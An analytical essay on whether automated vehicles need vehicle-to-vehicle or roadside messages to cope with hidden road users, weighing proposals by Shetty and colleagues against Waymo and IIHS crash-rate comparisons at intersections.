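RSS is also less exact about hidden road users than about following distances. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* left out the RSS rule on limited visibility because it was too vague to formalise. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* reports that the company checked RSS against 37 crash scenarios from NHTSA and found none in which it assigned blame contrary to common sense. That check tested how RSS assigns blame after a crash, so it offers little evidence of how much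 a cautious vehicle would delay traffic.

### What messages can and cannot supply

Because pedestrians and most red-light violators send no messages, Shetty and colleagues propose roadside sensors. On a 30 mph road, they would place one 56 metres before the conflict zone, so that an oncoming driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react could still stop. That driver would need a receiver to get the sensor's message. If the message went to the automated vehicle instead, the vehicle would have about 4.2 seconds' notice, enough to hold back if it hadn't started to turn.

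Vehicles could also share what their sensors detect. If 10 percent of vehicles had suitable sensors and radios, a hidden car would have a 10 percent chance of broadcasting its own position. If three other vehicles could see it, the chance that at least one of the four would report it would rise to 34 percent. Shared perception therefore needs fewer equipped vehicles than IMA to be useful, and it can also report people without radios. But positioning errors would affect these reports too.

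Knowing where a car is doesn't reveal what its driver will do. Shetty and colleagues suggest that vehicles could agree on a manoeuvre by radio, so that neither has to predict the other. This could work between two automated vehicles, but a human driver about to run a red light hasn't agreed to a manoeuvre, so an automated vehicle would still have to predict what that driver will do.

Messages can also be wrong. A false report of a car briefly delays the vehicle, but a false report of an empty lane could lead it into a crash. Even so, the sensor doesn't have to be perfect. In Shetty and colleagues' left-turn model, a blind turn across a lane with 300 cars an hour (an invented figure) leads to a conflict about 8 percent of the time. A sensor that missed one car in 20 would reduce the chance to 0.4 percent, below the 2.1 percent allowed by their San Francisco benchmark.

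This assumes that the misses are random and that the vehicle turns only when the sensor reports an empty lane. If a sensor regularly missed motorcycles, or froze and kept reporting an empty lane, vehicles that relied on it could be in more danger than those that crept forward to check the lane. Late messages pose a similar risk because a car at 25 mph travels 11 metres in a second.

Shetty and colleagues concede that relying on messages exposes vehicles to attacks, and that equipping roads and vehicles would take a lot of time and money. They call for research to reduce both problems. A vehicle can limit the danger from attacks by using messages only to become more cautious. But then a report that the lane is empty could never shorten its wait, and the gain in traffic flow would disappear.

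Some messages would be useful even when a car has a clear view. SPaT could give the car a second reading of the light if its cameras misread the signal, which some complaints in the Tesla investigation allege has happened.

### Guaranteed safety or better than human drivers

Shetty and colleagues show that an automated vehicle that receives no messages can't guarantee safety in several common situations. Human drivers can't guarantee it either. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

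Shetty and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their 443-second wait comes from a standard weaker than guaranteed safety, which they based on San Francisco's worst intersection for left turns. But they apply it only to a single manoeuvre. An automated fleet could be no better than people at blind left turns and still have far fewer crashes overall, because it doesn't drive drunk or look at a phone, and it could also make fewer blind turns.

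But an overall average can hide a problem for one group of road users. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate. The estimate rests on only three crashes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. With more miles driven, Waymo now reports nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected of human drivers. A standard of "better than human" needs enough data to check each group separately.

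### The forecast of decades

In 2020, Shetty and colleagues did not expect automated vehicles to be widely deployed for the next few decades. At the time, Waymo operated mainly in the suburbs of Phoenix and used fully driverless cars for 5 to 10 percent of its rides. Shetty and colleagues doubted that driving in such easy conditions could show how automated vehicles would perform in dense cities.

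By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. In July, Waymo said anyone could hail its cars in more than ten cities. By June a recall covered nearly 4,000 of its vehicles, still a tiny share of the vehicles on American roads. The forecast was too pessimistic about driverless cars in dense cities, but it could still be right about how long they will take to replace most human drivers.

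### How often driverless cars crash at intersections

Three comparisons cover crashes at intersections or between vehicles on crossing paths. The first is a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The second is Waymo's later update of those figures on its website. IIHS carried out the third (Teoh and colleagues) independently, using Waymo's published mileage.

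| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Reduction compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Between vehicles at intersections, with an injury | 96% (87 to 99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | The same, with an airbag deployed | 91% (76 to 98%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Between vehicles at intersections, with an injury: 15, against 404 expected | 96% (94 to 98%) |
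| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | The same, with an airbag deployed: 12, against 241 expected | 95% (91 to 97%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | T-bone and angle crashes serious enough to report to police: 23 | 61% (41 to 74%) |

The intervals in the two Waymo rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and account only for random variation in those counts, not for errors in the benchmark.

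Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction partly because they counted less serious crashes. They read the companies' accounts of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They also included every crash of these types, regardless of who was responsible. Across all crash types, they judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless cases, and possibly in five more.

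The choice of benchmark matters too, most of all in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts police figures for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and the same adjustment would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area.

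Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since busy streets have more crashes per mile, but it makes a large difference. Against a benchmark of 1.9, the reduction in San Francisco injury crashes would be 64 percent instead of 90. The result for intersections depends much less on the weighting. Even if Waymo's benchmark were too high by the same factor in every city, the expected number of intersection injury crashes would fall from 404 to about 112, and the actual 15 would still be 87 percent fewer.

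Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better, because nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside. The airbag counts depend less on whether a car is occupied, and they show almost the same reduction.

No other company publishes the mileage needed for such a comparison, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large in driverless operation as among human drivers.

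A smaller share doesn't by itself mean fewer crashes per mile, but the per-mile difference can be estimated for Waymo. In a version of Jang's comparison where nearly every car was Waymo's, the ratio was 0.09 to 0.32. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate. Multiplying the two suggests that Waymo's cars have roughly 90 to 97 percent fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile than human drivers, close to Waymo's own result for intersections.

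Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and it matched the official crash type in only 74 percent of the cases that could be checked. Without the model's classifications, Jang could still show a smaller share in the basic comparison, but not after adjusting the human data to match where automated vehicles drive. By contrast, an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang cites, found that accidents involving automated and driver-assistance vehicles were 1.98 times as frequent as human drivers' accidents in turning conditions. That study combined the two kinds of vehicle, so it is weaker evidence about driverless cars.

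### What the record can show about hidden road users

None of these comparisons records whether a vehicle or pedestrian was hidden before the crash. The reduction could come largely from cars that obey signals, keep to the speed limit and don't get distracted, even if they handle blocked views no better than people do. Hidden vehicles still cause crashes, such as the Cruise taxi's collision with a fire engine.

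Waymo's record is, however, evidence against the claim that half of all crashes are unavoidable without connectivity. If that were true of injury crashes at intersections, Waymo should have had about 200 of them, but it had 15. Few American intersections broadcast messages to vehicles, so such messages can't explain the difference. Either hidden road users cause a much smaller share of these crashes than Shetty and colleagues suggest, or the cars can usually avoid such crashes with the information they have.

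Automated vehicles without connectivity may avoid crashes by waiting longer or taking detours. Crash counts don't include those delays, so they can't show whether driving safely without connectivity slows traffic too much. To find out, researchers would need to know how long the cars wait to turn left when their view is blocked, and how often they choose another route.

Fault in past crashes says little about whether automated vehicles need connectivity, because a message might prevent a crash caused by another driver running a red light. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly the company's fault was a mechanical failure. In Jang's data, the automated vehicle was already stationary in 20 percent of crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles. When the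 automated vehicle had already stopped, warning the other driver would probably have helped more than warning the automated vehicle.

Connectivity could have prevented at most Waymo's 15 injury crashes, or one per 18 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 27 times as many over the same distance. Warnings from intersections could therefore prevent far more crashes among ordinary cars than among Waymo's, provided that the drivers have receivers and respond in time.
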